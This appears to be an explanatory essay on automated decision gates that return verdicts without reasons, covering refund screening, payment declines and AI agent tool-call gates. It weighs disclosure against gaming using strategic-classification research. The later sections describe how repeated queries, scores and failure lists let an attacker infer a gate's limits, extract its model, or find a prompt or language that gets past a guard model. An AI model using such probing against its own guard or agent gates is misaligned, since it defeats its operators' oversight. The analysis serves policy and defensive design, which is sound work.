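# AI decision gates that return a verdict but not their reasons

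## What a gate can return and who sees it

A decision gate is an automated check that allows or stops a request, a claim or an action by an AI agent (a language model that uses software tools on someone's behalf). Payment companies run gates on card charges, cloud providers run them on commands to their servers, and shops run them on returned goods. A newer kind checks an AI agent's tool calls and blocks those that would break the deploying company's rules. At minimum, a gate returns a verdict, such as allow or block, and some gates add a reason. A gate is verdict-only if the recipient gets the verdict but nothing about why.

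The operator is the organisation that runs a gate and is accountable for its verdicts. Operators often withhold reasons because they expect people who know the rules to get around them. But withholding reasons also makes wrong verdicts harder to notice and challenge. How much each point matters depends on what the operator discloses and to whom.

### The parts of a gate

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund headphones that arrived broken, and the shop's automated gate refuses. Real retailers use such gates, and some hire a firm called The Retail Equation to screen returns.

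*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale), a standard for the messages that software exchanges with a gate, splits the gate's input into a subject, an action, a resource and a context. In the example, these are the customer, the refund, the order, and circumstances such as the date. The shop may add anything it has on file about her, including earlier returns.

A gate can also return its policy, meaning the rules, criteria and thresholds it applies. The Retail Equation's *Was your return denied?*, a page for refused shoppers, gives two grounds for a warning or denial: the return breaks the retailer's own rules (too late, no receipt, too many returns in the period), or the history linked to it indicates a high risk of fraud or abuse. A shopper could check the rules against her own receipts, but not the risk estimate.

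The reasoning is the set of steps from input to verdict. It may be a comparison of a date with a 30-day limit, a statistical model's calculation of a number from a purchase history, or several paragraphs that a language model writes before giving an answer. The verdict can be a single true or false, which is all that the standard by Gazitt and colleagues requires a gate to return.

The last item is the log, the stored record of what happened. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) argue that properly examining a disputed decision requires the inputs, the state of the world at the time, and the version of the system then in use. If the shop retrains its risk model on Tuesday and keeps no copy of the old one, it can no longer reconstruct Monday's refusal.

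### From no signal to full reasoning

An operator can disclose more or less of this. The table runs from least to most, with the refund refusal at each step.

| Step | What the customer receives |
|---|---|
| Invisible intervention | No refusal. The refund button is missing from her order page, or her claim sits in a queue that nobody reads. |
| Bare verdict | "We cannot refund this order." |
| Verdict with a score | "We cannot refund this order. Risk score: 83." |
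| Reason category | "We cannot refund this order. Reason: return history." |
| Case-specific reason | "We cannot refund this order. You have returned five items without a receipt since June, and our limit is four." |
| Full reasoning | Every rule the gate tested, the data it used, the weight of each item in the score, the threshold, and any text a model wrote on the way to the verdict. |

A customer may not realise that there is a decision to dispute when an intervention is invisible, but she at least knows there is one if she receives a bare verdict. Information Today describes a practice close to a bare verdict, in which salespeople tell shoppers with high risk scores that the shop will deny any future returns, and that they can ask The Retail Equation for their report or file a dispute there.

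A score means little unless the customer knows the threshold and which end of the scale is bad. Outside accounts of The Retail Equation's score disagree on which end that is. MPR News' *Best Buy's return policy* (2018) reports that returns are refused when the score exceeds a threshold that each retailer sets. The lawsuit covered in Bloomberg Law's *Sephora, Retail Equation Misused Customer Data, Lawsuit Alleges* claims that returns were refused when the score fell below a threshold.

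A reason category names the part of the policy that led to the block, while a case-specific reason names the fact about the customer that did. A case-specific reason is often a counterfactual explanation, which states how the verdict would have changed had some input been different ("with one fewer return, we would have paid"). Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that many such statements can be true of one decision at once. The operator can therefore pick the one that suits it and give the customer a true reason that hides a more awkward one. A stated reason may also be false. An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the verdict, and the wording of a refusal can't guarantee that it does.

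The table ranks the steps by how much the customer learns about her own case. The order might be different if they were ranked by how much a cheat learns about the policy, because a score that changes with every attempt may help him more than a category that stays the same.

### One gate, several audiences

The customer in the example is the decision subject, the person the gate decides about. Others could also read a reason if the gate gave one. If she had her AI assistant file the claim, the assistant is a blocked agent and has to retry, ask her for a receipt, or give up. The developer who built the gate wants to know whether it works, and the shop has to answer for it. An auditor, a regulator, or the public may also ask about it. The readers could also include a customer who wants to cheat.

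Operators already give these readers different information. When a card payment fails, the payment company Stripe returns a decline code to the merchant. If the card has expired or the security code was mistyped, Stripe doesn't restrict what the merchant tells the customer. If the decline code indicates suspected fraud, a lost or stolen card, or a match on the merchant's own block list, Stripe instructs the merchant to show the customer a generic decline, so only the merchant sees the reason category. This distinction seems sensible, because an honest customer can fix a typing error and a warning can help a thief. But an honest cardholder whom the merchant has blocked by mistake also sees only the generic decline.

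When Amazon's cloud service refuses a command, some operations return an encoded message along with the error. The message is encoded because the details may contain privileged information that the requester should not see, according to AWS's manual page *decode_authorization_message*. A colleague with the right permission can decode it to learn whether a rule expressly forbade the command or no rule allowed it, and to see the values the gate checked. Gazitt and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a response containing two reasons, one for administrators that identifies the policy by number and one for users that reads only "Insufficient privileges. Contact your administrator".

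For AI agents, *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gate that keeps its policy on a separate machine. The agent has no credentials to read or change the policy, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can't use it to do either. Every decision still enters an audit record. How much a blocked agent should be told is a newer question. The OpenID Foundation's draft *ARAP* (2026) observes that in older systems a denial usually meant a misconfiguration or an attack, and the right response was to log it, raise an alert or refuse. Modern systems increasingly need permissions to change while a task is running, and then someone has to work out what should happen after a denial.

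Sometimes the operator does not have the reasons. Information Today reports that when one shopper appealed to Best Buy, the American electronics chain, it sent him back to The Retail Equation. Stripe says the reason is unknown for about a dozen of its decline codes, and for most of them it refers the customer to the bank that issued the card.

Sorting people into audiences is hard because the audiences overlap. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, a law article on secrecy in automated decisions, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) note that decision subjects and commercial competitors are also members of the public, so they learn whatever the public learns. They propose giving the most sensitive details to intermediaries: independent auditors, expert agencies, or a court that restricts who may read the file. They also propose phased disclosure, in which more detail is released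 if the early disclosures look bad. They concede that intermediaries have their own interests and that it matters who pays the auditor.

### Three kinds of opacity

People who complain that a gate is a "black box" may mean different things. One is that nobody can interpret the model. The shop could publish every number inside its risk model and still be unable to explain why this history scored 83.

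A gate may produce no reasoning beyond the match between a claim and a rule. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a preprint from the company Corners, presents a gate of this sort for AI agents. A language model helps turn a written policy into fixed rules beforehand, but at run time the gate only tests each tool call against those rules, which takes microseconds. Once a developer knows which rule fired and on what facts, the gate has no further reasoning to release.

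Some gates record their reasons, but the operator withholds them. Someone at the shop could read the log entry out over the telephone, but company policy is not to. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls this "shallow" opacity and treats it as a matter of power structures, as distinct from opacity that comes from the method of processing. The sociologist Jenna Burrell made a similar distinction in 2016. *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises her three kinds of opacity: intentional concealment, a mismatch between machine-learning mathematics and human reasoning, and technical illiteracy, where the information is available but the reader lacks the training to use it.

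The dispute over verdict-only gates is chiefly about withheld reasoning, but a customer cannot tell this from the other cases, since "We cannot refund this order" fits all of them. The cases can also overlap. For example, the shop's risk model may be uninterpretable while the purchase records it used, the threshold and the log entry are all readable. For roughly this reason, Cofone and Strandburg think people overstate the importance of technical opacity. In their view, an operator can disclose a good deal about even the most inscrutable model.

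### What each use of a reason requires

Contesting means demanding that a past decision be revoked. Huang and Grote describe it as backward-looking and adversarial, because the person contesting starts from the belief that the decision was wrong. In their view, contesting requires only information strong enough to trigger a review, even if it isn't strong enough to overturn the decision.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives a formal account of what could count as such information, and it carries over to the refund. Let $y = 1$ if the claim is honest. The shop would like to pay exactly the honest claims, but it cannot observe $y$. So it accepts some risk and sets a threshold $\tau$, aiming to pay if $p(x) > \tau$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that a claim with the true facts $x$ is honest. The shop does not have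 $p$ or $x$ either, so the gate uses a model's estimate $\hat{p}$ and the shop's own records $\tilde{x}$, and pays if $\hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$.

A refusal can go wrong at each of these substitutions. The records may be false, for example if the shop filed another customer's returns under her name. The estimate may be arbitrary, which is evident if other equally well-supported models would have led to payment. Even a correct probability can be wrong about her, because honest people sometimes have suspicious-looking histories. The courier's photograph of a crushed box would then outweigh it. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanation methods, including counterfactuals, reveal only that the model errs somewhere near her case, which is weak ground for reversing her own refusal.

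Recourse means changing something to get a different decision in future. The customer accepts the refusal as valid and asks what she can change next time, such as keeping her receipts. Huang and Grote note that the useful facts for contesting a decision are often ones she cannot change, such as age or race, because a decision that depends on them may be illegitimate. A single counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes. A shop that answers every complaint with advice about receipts is offering recourse to people who may have wanted to contest the decision.

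To debug a gate, its developer needs a record of which rule fired on which input, over many cases. Yu and colleagues found that a rule requiring authentication before any action had blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could proceed. They also replayed rules over recordings of an agent working without the gate. In runs where the agent had completed its task, one rule would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool. That rule was paired with that tool during development, and the figures come from the company's tests of its own product. A customer who met such a rule would see one refusal and would need the logs to see the pattern.

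An auditor checks whether the gate as a whole follows the rules it should and how its errors are distributed, and can often do this without the reason for any single refusal. Cofone and Strandburg want operators to publish an error profile, which gives the rates of false positives (here, honest claims that the gate blocks) and false negatives (dishonest claims that it lets through), overall and for significant subgroups. They hold that these figures raise no legitimate worry about cheating. Error rates can be hard to measure, since a shop that refuses a claim may never find out whether it was honest, but an auditor can still calculate the share of each group's claims that the gate refused.

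Records can settle an audit without anyone explaining the algorithm. Aler Tubella and colleagues recount how Lufthansa's automated pricing raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition authority rejected the airline's argument that the algorithm had acted autonomously. It cleared Lufthansa after the airline showed that the cheaper booking classes were filling up and that the price range in each class was comparable to earlier years.

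### Leakage and unaccountable error

Leakage is what an outsider can learn about the policy from the gate's outputs. If the shop states that its limit is four returns without a receipt, a cheat can stop at four. Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as strategic behaviour that wins people favourable decisions they do not deserve. They expressly exclude customers who use the same information to qualify properly or to escape an unjustified refusal. Gaming wastes effort and makes the gate's signals less informative, which can also hurt honest claimants. Retailers have money at stake, since 11 percent of store returns are considered fraudulent, according to the MPR News piece.

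The opposite worry is that nobody has to account for a gate's errors. In the Sephora suit, a shopper alleges that a secret risk score led the cosmetics chain to refuse valid returns. Inside Class Actions' *Court Grants in Part Dismissal of Certain Privacy Claims* (2022), which reports on a ruling that dismissed some of the claims, says the score allegedly drew on purchase histories, social media, sex and race. A shopper who sees neither the score nor the data behind it would struggle to find out whether these allegations are true in her case.

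Cofone and Strandburg add that an operator who cites the danger of cheats may be sincere or may be hiding a badly designed gate, so outsiders should not accept the claim without question. They argue that disclosure can be worthwhile even when the danger is real, because it is one of the main ways to find out whether the operator is sincere. Whether that holds for the refund gate depends on how much a given reason would help a cheat and how often the gate refuses honest people. The shop can estimate both better than anyone else, but it has a stake in the answer.

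## When secret rules prevent gaming

A shop that keeps its refund rules secret assumes that people would change what they submit if they knew the rules, and that its verdicts would get worse as a result. Computer scientists study this under the name strategic classification. In their models, a decider chooses a rule knowing that people will alter their details to pass, which takes them some effort or money. Some results favour secrecy and others favour publication, depending largely on what people can change and how easily they can change it.

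### A game between decider and applicant

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that pupils do better at school if their parents own many books. An admissions office could use the number of books to pick pupils. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who heard about the rule could buy hundreds and never open them. The number would then predict very little.

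They model this as a game between "Jury", which makes the decisions, and "Contestant", which stands for all the applicants. An applicant has true features $x$, which come from a distribution $D$. The correct decision about her is $h(x)$, which equals $1$ for acceptance and $-1$ for rejection. Jury moves first and publishes a rule $f$. Contestant reads the rule and replaces each $x$ with new features $\Delta(x)$, at a cost of $c(x, \Delta(x))$. Jury's payoff is the probability of deciding correctly about the original applicant:

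$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))]$$

Contestant's payoff is the average value of the decisions minus the cost of the changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(\Delta(x)) - c(x, \Delta(x))]$$

An applicant gains 2 by going from rejection ($-1$) to acceptance ($1$). So an applicant whom the rule would reject changes her features only if switching to a set of features it accepts costs her less than 2, and she picks the set that costs least. Everyone else keeps their original features.

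Jury can plan for this. Suppose each applicant has a single score, those above 0 deserve acceptance, and applicants will put in the effort to raise their scores by up to 2 points if that gets them accepted. If Jury sets the bar at 0, everyone who starts above −2 gets in. If it sets the bar at 2, only those who start above 0 get in, so Jury makes no mistakes even though its rule is public. But deserving applicants who start between 0 and 2 now have to spend effort raising scores that already merited acceptance.

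Real deciders have to learn $h$ from examples. Hardt and colleagues prove that a learner can get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy, with a reasonable amount of computation, if the cost of gaming has the form $c(x,y) = \max\{0, c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$. The books example fits this form, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books. For general cost functions, they show that even getting near the best accuracy is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find an efficient method.

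The best possible accuracy may also be poor. If people can change a feature without effort or expense, a published rule that relies on it can't distinguish between them. Hardt and colleagues accept that their analysis may sometimes show that secrecy is necessary. But they doubt that secrecy lasts, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

### Guessing at a secret rule

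*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that plans for gaming in this way and then keeps its rule secret. People in the model look at what happened to others and form a guess, $\hat{f}$, about the rule. Similarly, a data-donation project in Germany collected samples from the public to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's secret credit score.

They define the price of opacity as the firm's error rate when people respond to their guess, minus its error rate when people respond to the true rule:

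$$\text{POP} = \text{err}(f, \hat{f}) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

If the price is positive, the firm would make fewer mistakes by publishing.

Guessing slightly below a secret bar can do much more harm than guessing slightly above it. In the score example, suppose the bar is at 2 but people believe it is at 1.9. Applicants who find it worthwhile raise their scores to 1.9, and the firm rejects them all. Those already between 1.9 and 2 do nothing because they think they will pass, and they are rejected too. The firm therefore rejects every deserving applicant who starts between 0 and 2, which is about 48% of all applicants if scores follow a standard normal distribution. The share would be the same if people had guessed 1.99. If they instead believe the bar is at 2.1, most deserving applicants overshoot and get in. The firm loses only the 4% or so of applicants who start between 0 and 0.1 and think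 the bar is out of reach.

Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose outcome depends on whether the rule is public the enlargement set, $E$. They prove that everyone in $E$ would pass under the published rule and fails under the secret one. They also prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever

$$\Pr[x \in E] > 2\,\text{err}(f^*, f^*) + 2\epsilon_1$$

Here $f^*$ is the best rule the firm could have published, and $\epsilon_1$ is the extra error of the rule it actually has. Secrecy corrects a mistake for anyone in $E$ who doesn't deserve to pass. This group can't be larger than the published rule's total error, $\text{err}(f^*, f^*) + \epsilon_1$. If $E$ is more than twice that size, secrecy must create more mistakes than it corrects.

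In a simulation much like the score example, secrecy raised the error rate by about 0.5 when each person had seen only a few past decisions. The increase levelled off near 0.3 once they had seen about 100, even though their guesses were nearly right by then. The researchers also used 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper to simulate applicants who adjusted features such as card use and credit enquiries. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and still by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. Applicants with few contacts on the site were at a disadvantage because they had less to learn from. One simulated applicant would have qualified on her true details, but the lender had turned down all but one of her contacts, so she changed her details and was refused the loan.

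These results count only against raising the bar in expectation of cheating and then hiding it. For example, a shop that expects fakes might secretly require two photos of the damage, and then refuse honest customers who send one. A firm that hides its bar without raising it may do better. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the "price of opacity" can be negative, and that a secretive firm that ignores gaming can sometimes beat the best published rule. The loan figures measure agreement with Prosper's own risk scores, so they don't show how many borrowers would have repaid.

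### When openness changes what people do

Publishing a rule may also lead people to become better candidates. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examines this with a model of hiring. In the model, some features make a person better at the job, while others are only correlated with job performance. The model assumes that a correlated feature takes almost no effort to fake once applicants know about it, and that nobody tries to guess it while it is secret.

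Wang and colleagues find a broad set of conditions under which the firm gains by publishing, even though those assumptions seem to favour secrecy. In some cases even its predictions improve. Publication makes the easily faked feature useless as a signal, so applicants who want to stand out have to put effort into things that matter for the job, though this doesn't always leave them better off.

The study did not address privacy or competition as reasons for secrecy, according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary. Huang says there that the results extend to other settings in which a firm tries to learn people's private information. However, the results seem to fit refunds poorly. A job applicant can take a course and become more employable, but someone whose headphones arrived intact can't do anything to become entitled to a refund. The only way publishing a refund rule can help is by telling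 honest customers what to send.

### A thousand refund claims

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund claims for damaged goods, 900 honest and 100 dishonest. Its gate approves a claim only if the customer attaches a photo of the damage. The numbers here are invented.

If the rule is secret, the gate refuses 90 honest customers who didn't think to attach a photo and pays 20 dishonest claims that happen to include a convincing one. If the shop publishes the rule, nearly every honest customer sends a photo, and the gate refuses only 9. But most dishonest customers now find or fake a photo, and the gate pays 80 of them. Suppose a wrong payment is $c$ times as bad as a wrong refusal.

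| Rule | Honest claims refused | Dishonest claims paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo, secret | 90 | 20 | $90 + 20c$ |
| Photo, published | 9 | 80 | $9 + 80c$ |
| Carrier's record, published | 9 | 20 | $9 + 20c$ |

Secrecy is better when $90 + 20c < 9 + 80c$, or $c > 1.35$, where $c$ is how many times as bad a wrong payment is as a wrong refusal. The threshold is $81/60$ because publishing the rule prevents 81 wrong refusals of honest customers but lets through 60 more cheats. If the two errors are equally bad, the shop should publish, because total mistakes fall from 110 to 89. If a wrong payment is twice as bad, it should keep the rule secret.

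The answer also depends on how common cheating is. If the error rates stay the same but only 10 of the 1,000 claims are dishonest, publishing the rules prevents about 89 wrong refusals of honest customers and lets through 6 more cheats. Secrecy is then better only if a wrong payment is at least about 15 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

The shop could instead ask for the delivery company's record of damage, which customers can request but can't forge. Publishing this rule still reduces wrong refusals to 9, and wrong payments stay at 20 because knowing the rule doesn't help anyone fake a record. Publishing the record rule therefore beats keeping the photo rule secret by 81 at every value of $c$. In the terms that Hardt and colleagues use, the shop has replaced a feature that costs very little to change with one that costs more to change than the refund is worth. This only works if the delivery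 company keeps good records. If honest customers often couldn't get one, wrong refusals might go back up to 90 or more.

### Weak proxies and self-serving secrecy

Cofone and Strandburg offer a general explanation for the difference between the photo and the carrier's record. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the decision is meant to depend on, which here is whether the goods arrived broken. They argue that disclosure causes serious gaming only when four conditions hold. The proxy must be loose enough to be gamed, people must be able to change the feature it measures, the change must be worthwhile for them, and it must leave their true eligibility the same. The photo meets all four conditions, but the carrier's record doesn't meet the second because customers can't alter it.

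They conclude that good proxies are usually safe to publish. They imagine a charity that wants employees devoted to community service. If it looks for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, hardly anyone without that devotion will do the work just to get the job. Many people would do a single ten-hour stint for that reason, but a stint that short is little evidence of devotion anyway. They also think gaming is a weak reason to hide a very bad proxy, because such a proxy rejects so many deserving people that those who game it may well be correcting its mistakes. For proxies of middling quality, which are the hard cases, they accept that secrecy is sometimes the best option if a better proxy would cost too much.

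Cofone and Strandburg's main argument is about who gets to make this judgement. They regard operators as agents who act on the public's behalf but have different interests and are hard to observe, which economists call a principal-agent problem. They extend this familiar view of government agencies to private firms that decide about jobs, housing, education and credit, because the law already requires those firms to serve public aims such as preventing discrimination. A refund gate is a weaker case, since less is at stake for the customer.

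Even so, the refund example shows how the shop's and the customer's interests can diverge. Suppose the headphones cost \$100. A wrong payment costs the shop \$100, while a wrong refusal may cost it \$20 in lost business, ignoring the \$100 it keeps. For the shop, $c$ is at least 5, so it prefers secrecy. But a wrong refusal also costs the customer the \$100 she was owed. If we count her loss too, a wrong refusal costs \$120, $c$ falls to about 0.83, and publishing is better. The shop could be sincerely worried about cheats and still make the wrong choice for everyone taken together.

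Secrecy can also hide poor work. Cofone and Strandburg discuss a CV-screening system at Amazon that disadvantaged women, probably because the company had trained it on its own past hiring records. An employer with plenty of applicants loses little by overlooking qualified women, so it has little reason to look for this kind of error, and the rejected applicants can't see it. Cofone and Strandburg argue that police departments that buy crime-prediction software have a similar incentive, because they will complain if it misses a crime but not if it flags the wrong place or person.

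They want outsiders to use the published error profile to detect such problems. An overall figure isn't enough. In one of their examples, a system is right 90% of the time overall, but 97% of the time for one group and 65% for another. A gap like this should create a rebuttable presumption in favour of more disclosure, so the operator must either justify the gap or reveal more about how the system works. An unexplained imbalance between the two kinds of error should have the same effect. They also suggest checking whether the operator is consistent. If it already approves many undeserving people and seems untroubled by this, its sudden concern about gaming is suspicious.

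This last test is harder to apply than it sounds, because Cofone and Strandburg allow an error profile to use either numbers or percentages, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions. In the refund example, the secret photo rule wrongly refuses 90 people and wrongly pays 20, so the shop appears strict about cheats. But it refuses 10% of honest claims and pays 20% of dishonest ones, so by percentages it appears lax.

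### Matching the disclosure to the reader

Cofone and Strandburg want regulators to decide separately what each audience receives, when, and under what legal power. The first things to disclose are the error profile, the distribution of decisions across groups, and the method behind the estimates. Further disclosure depends on the quality of the proxy. If the proxy is bad, disclosure should be broad. A good proxy can usually be public as well, at least where no commercial secrets are involved, unless the operator can explain why its link to the truth is unusually fragile. For middling proxies, the public would get the parts that nobody can game, and an oversight body would get the rest.

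An operator can disclose more than error rates without publishing the full rule. It can describe its method in general terms, though Cofone and Strandburg warn that a statement about "fairness" doesn't reveal whether the training data favoured one group. It can say where its data came from and how well they represent the people it decides about. It can also release code with the sensitive lines removed, or state what the system is for and where it shouldn't be used. Cofone and Strandburg treat trade secrets as a separate reason for withholding information, mainly from competitors.

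For the refund gate, this might mean telling customers to request a carrier's record, publishing refusal rates by age group and region, and giving an auditor the fraud model's weights and thresholds. Honest customers would then have what they need for their claims without the company revealing much that a cheat could use.

### Attackers who need one success

Cofone and Strandburg's argument applies best when many people each want one ordinary decision. It is weaker when someone can try many times and needs to succeed only once, such as an attacker looking for a prompt that gets past a guard model (a model that screens another model's inputs, outputs or actions).

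Cofone and Strandburg presume that accurate gates are safe to publish, but they base this on average error rates. A gate may judge 99.9% of ordinary requests correctly and still have one gap that a determined attacker could use every time. They recognise a version of this problem. If only gang members visit a certain hideout, being seen there is nearly perfect evidence of membership, but the gang can move as soon as it learns that the police are watching. They would let the police keep the surveillance secret and rely on a supervisor to review it, much as a magistrate reviews a request for a search warrant. An operator facing skilled attackers could often make a similar case for secrecy, so the presumption would justify publication less often there.

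Secrecy helps less the more attempts an attacker gets. Suppose a secret rule lets through 20% of his attempts and a published one lets through 80%. That difference is large if he gets one attempt, but with ten independent attempts he has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once even under the secret rule. Real attempts aren't independent, since he may learn something about the rule from each refusal. Secrecy therefore helps more if attempts are expensive, rare or likely to get him caught. If the secret rule lets through one attempt in 1,000 and the operator closes the attacker's account after a few failures, keeping the details from him could help a great deal.

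High stakes don't justify relying on secrecy alone. If one wrong approval is as bad as 10,000 wrong refusals, the secret photo rule is far better than the published one, but it still lets 20 cheats through. An operator in this position needs a stronger check, and can then consider whether hiding the details adds anything.

Error rates can also help attackers, which complicates the claim that such rates are always safe to publish. Cofone and Strandburg mostly have demographic groups in mind, and people can't easily change their age or ethnicity. But an attacker can choose to be in some other groups. If a shop reported that it wrongly pays 40% of dishonest claims on overseas orders and 5% on domestic ones, cheats would order from abroad. An attacker could also use a guard model's error rates by language to decide which language to write in. An operator could publish error rates only for groups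 that people can't choose, and give the rest to an auditor.

### Errors that nobody can count

Calculating error rates also requires knowing which decisions were wrong. Under the secret photo rule, the shop pays 830 claims and refuses 170, but it doesn't know that 90 of the refused claims were honest. After it publishes the rule, it pays 971. Of the 141 additional claims, 81 are honest and 60 are dishonest, but the shop sees only the total. If it believed that 20 of them were dishonest, it would calculate that secrecy is worthwhile only above $c = 6.05$. If it believed that 80 were, the threshold would be about 0.76. A shop that wanted to keep its rule secret could therefore choose a high estimate of the number of dishonest claims.

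Cofone and Strandburg reply that an operator with no idea of its error rates fails a minimum standard, and that regulators might reasonably ban the system until the operator has some idea of them. As a fallback, they suggest comparing outcomes across groups. They add that a duty to publish error rates would push operators to start measuring them, and they suggest approximate methods such as reviewing a sample of cases in depth or checking later how past decisions turned out.

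A sample would help the shop up to a point. If it investigated a random 50 of the 170 refused claims and could always discover the truth, it could typically estimate how many were honest to within about 20, so it might conclude that there were between 70 and 110. But a fake photo that fools the gate may also fool a human investigator. Comparing refusal rates between groups can't show whether one group is refused more often because the gate treats it unfairly or because more of its claims are dishonest. This is presumably why Cofone and Strandburg let the operator rebut the presumption, though an honest operator with no reliable data could have trouble doing so.

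Error rates that the shop collects while the rule is secret, even if measured perfectly, only reflect how people behave when they don't know the rule. The shop can learn from them that it wrongly refuses 90 customers and wrongly pays 20, but not that publishing the rule would change these numbers to 9 and 80.

### How much gaming would really happen

The models can't supply those numbers either, because the cost of gaming is one of their inputs. Hardt and colleagues assume that both players know it. When they tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, they wrote the cost function themselves, based roughly on the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message. Their method did better than a standard classifier even when this function was quite inaccurate, but that doesn't show how much real spammers would adapt. Ghalme and colleagues simulated their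 borrowers' reactions, and Wang and colleagues assumed that faking was nearly free. *From Opacity to Transparency*, a study of AI evaluation in recruitment, describes how openness may make interviewees less stressed but may also encourage them to present themselves opportunistically.

The result for the refund gate is sensitive to this unknown. If publication raised wrong payments from 20 to 40 instead of 80, secrecy would be better only above $c = 4.05$. The shop could find out more by telling a random half of its customers about the photo rule for a month and investigating a sample of claims from both halves. But customers talk to each other, and organised cheats may take longer than a month to adapt, so the trial would probably underestimate the eventual cost of gaming.

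## How much a verdict or a reason reveals about the policy

Hardt and colleagues doubted that a rule stays secret, because outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. Information theory gives a way to measure how quickly a cheat can do this and how much faster he could do it if the gate also gave reasons.

### Counting in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the number of possibilities. If a secret limit could take any of 1,024 values, finding it takes 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one.

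A gate that can return $k$ different outputs reveals at most $\log_2 k$ bits per decision on average. The limit is one bit for an allow-or-block verdict and three bits for a label from a list of eight. A reason that states a 10-bit threshold can reveal all 10 bits at once.

The average is often far below the maximum. If the gate refuses a request with probability $q$, its verdict reveals

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

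bits. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) illustrates this with a check on a random 64-bit password. One guess reveals about $3.5 \times 10^{-18}$ bits, since the answer is almost certainly no. If both answers were equally likely, the same check would reveal a full bit. A verdict-only gate therefore leaks fastest to someone who can choose requests with an even chance of passing.

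### Ten claims to find a limit

Suppose the refund gate pays any claim up to a secret limit between 0 and 10,240 euros. A cheat starts by claiming 5,120 euros. If the gate refuses, he tries 2,560, and if it pays, he tries 7,680. Each verdict halves the possible range, so after 10 verdicts he knows the limit to within $10{,}240/2^{10} = 10$ euros. If the first refusal had included the reason "our limit is 3,470 euros", he would have needed only one claim.

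Because the shop gave no reasons, he had to make nine extra claims to find its limit. The shop could choose the limit from a wider range, but doubling the range would add only one claim. Finding the limit to the nearest cent would take him 20 claims instead of 10, but he probably doesn't need that much precision.

A score can reveal much more about the policy than a verdict can. If the gate multiplies each of three facts about a customer by a secret weight, adds the results, and then adds a constant, every exact score gives a cheat one equation. Four well-chosen claims give him enough equations to work out the whole formula. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes an equation-solving attack of this kind, along with attacks on the online services of BigML and Amazon. It also covers attacks on services that return only the predicted class, which were less effective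 but still potentially harmful.

### Several conditions

With more than one condition, a bare refusal no longer shows which one the claim failed. Suppose the gate has separate limits on price, days since delivery and past spending on returned goods, and each could take any of 1,024 values. The cheat now needs 30 bits to identify all three limits. If he has one claim that passes, he can vary one feature at a time and find the limits in 30 verdicts. If each refusal lists every condition that the claim failed, there are eight possible answers, so each answer gives up to three bits. He can then search for all three limits at once with only 10 claims.

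Withholding reasons hinders a claimant far more if he has no passing claim to start from. Suppose the policy has ten yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a photo must show the packaging, and he can't guess any of the right settings. He may have to try nearly all 1,024 combinations, because a claim with one mistake gets the same refusal as a claim with ten.

| What the gate returns | One limit | Three limits | Ten requirements he can't guess |
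|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 10 claims | 30 claims | up to 1,023 claims |
| List of failed conditions | 10 claims | 10 claims | 1 claim |
| The limits or requirements themselves | 1 claim | 1 claim | 1 claim |

The last column works like a password. But a refund gate can't work much like one, because honest customers have to get through it without knowing the rule. If it pays most ordinary claims, a cheat can find a passing claim by imitating an ordinary customer. An operator can use password-like secrecy only where it is willing to block nearly everyone.

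### Random verdicts, claim limits and linked accounts

The shop could randomly reverse each verdict with probability $p$. A verdict would then reveal at most $1 - H(p)$ bits, as *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) explains for searching and sorting with unreliable answers. At $p = 0.1$ this is about 0.53 bits, so the cheat needs roughly 19 claims instead of 10, and a few more to be nearly certain. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) extends this kind of result to cases where errors are more common in one direction, which would suit a shop that prefers wrong refusals to wrong payments.

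This seems a bad choice for the shop, because it gives the wrong verdict to a tenth of all customers in order to add nine claims to one cheat's search. The shop could randomize only the verdicts on claims near the limit, which would spare most customers, but the cheat could still find the approximate limit quickly.

Limiting the number of claims works better, as long as the cheat has only one account. Three claims leave him with a range of $10{,}240/8 = 1{,}280$ euros. But four accounts with three claims each give him 12 verdicts, which is more than he needs, and four customers who share their verdicts on a forum get just as many.

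Delaying verdicts can help against linked accounts, because halving depends on seeing one verdict before choosing the next claim. If ten accounts have to file before any of them hears back, their best plan is to space their claims evenly, which narrows the limit to a range of about 930 euros. Getting within 10 euros would take 1,023 simultaneous claims. But the delay also makes honest customers wait for their money. The shop could instead change the limit every month to make the cheat start again, but then customers with identical claims would get different verdicts.

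### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Many gates use a trained model rather than a few fixed limits. In model extraction, an outsider builds a working copy of a model by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. A cheat who has a copy can test as many claims as he likes without the shop noticing.

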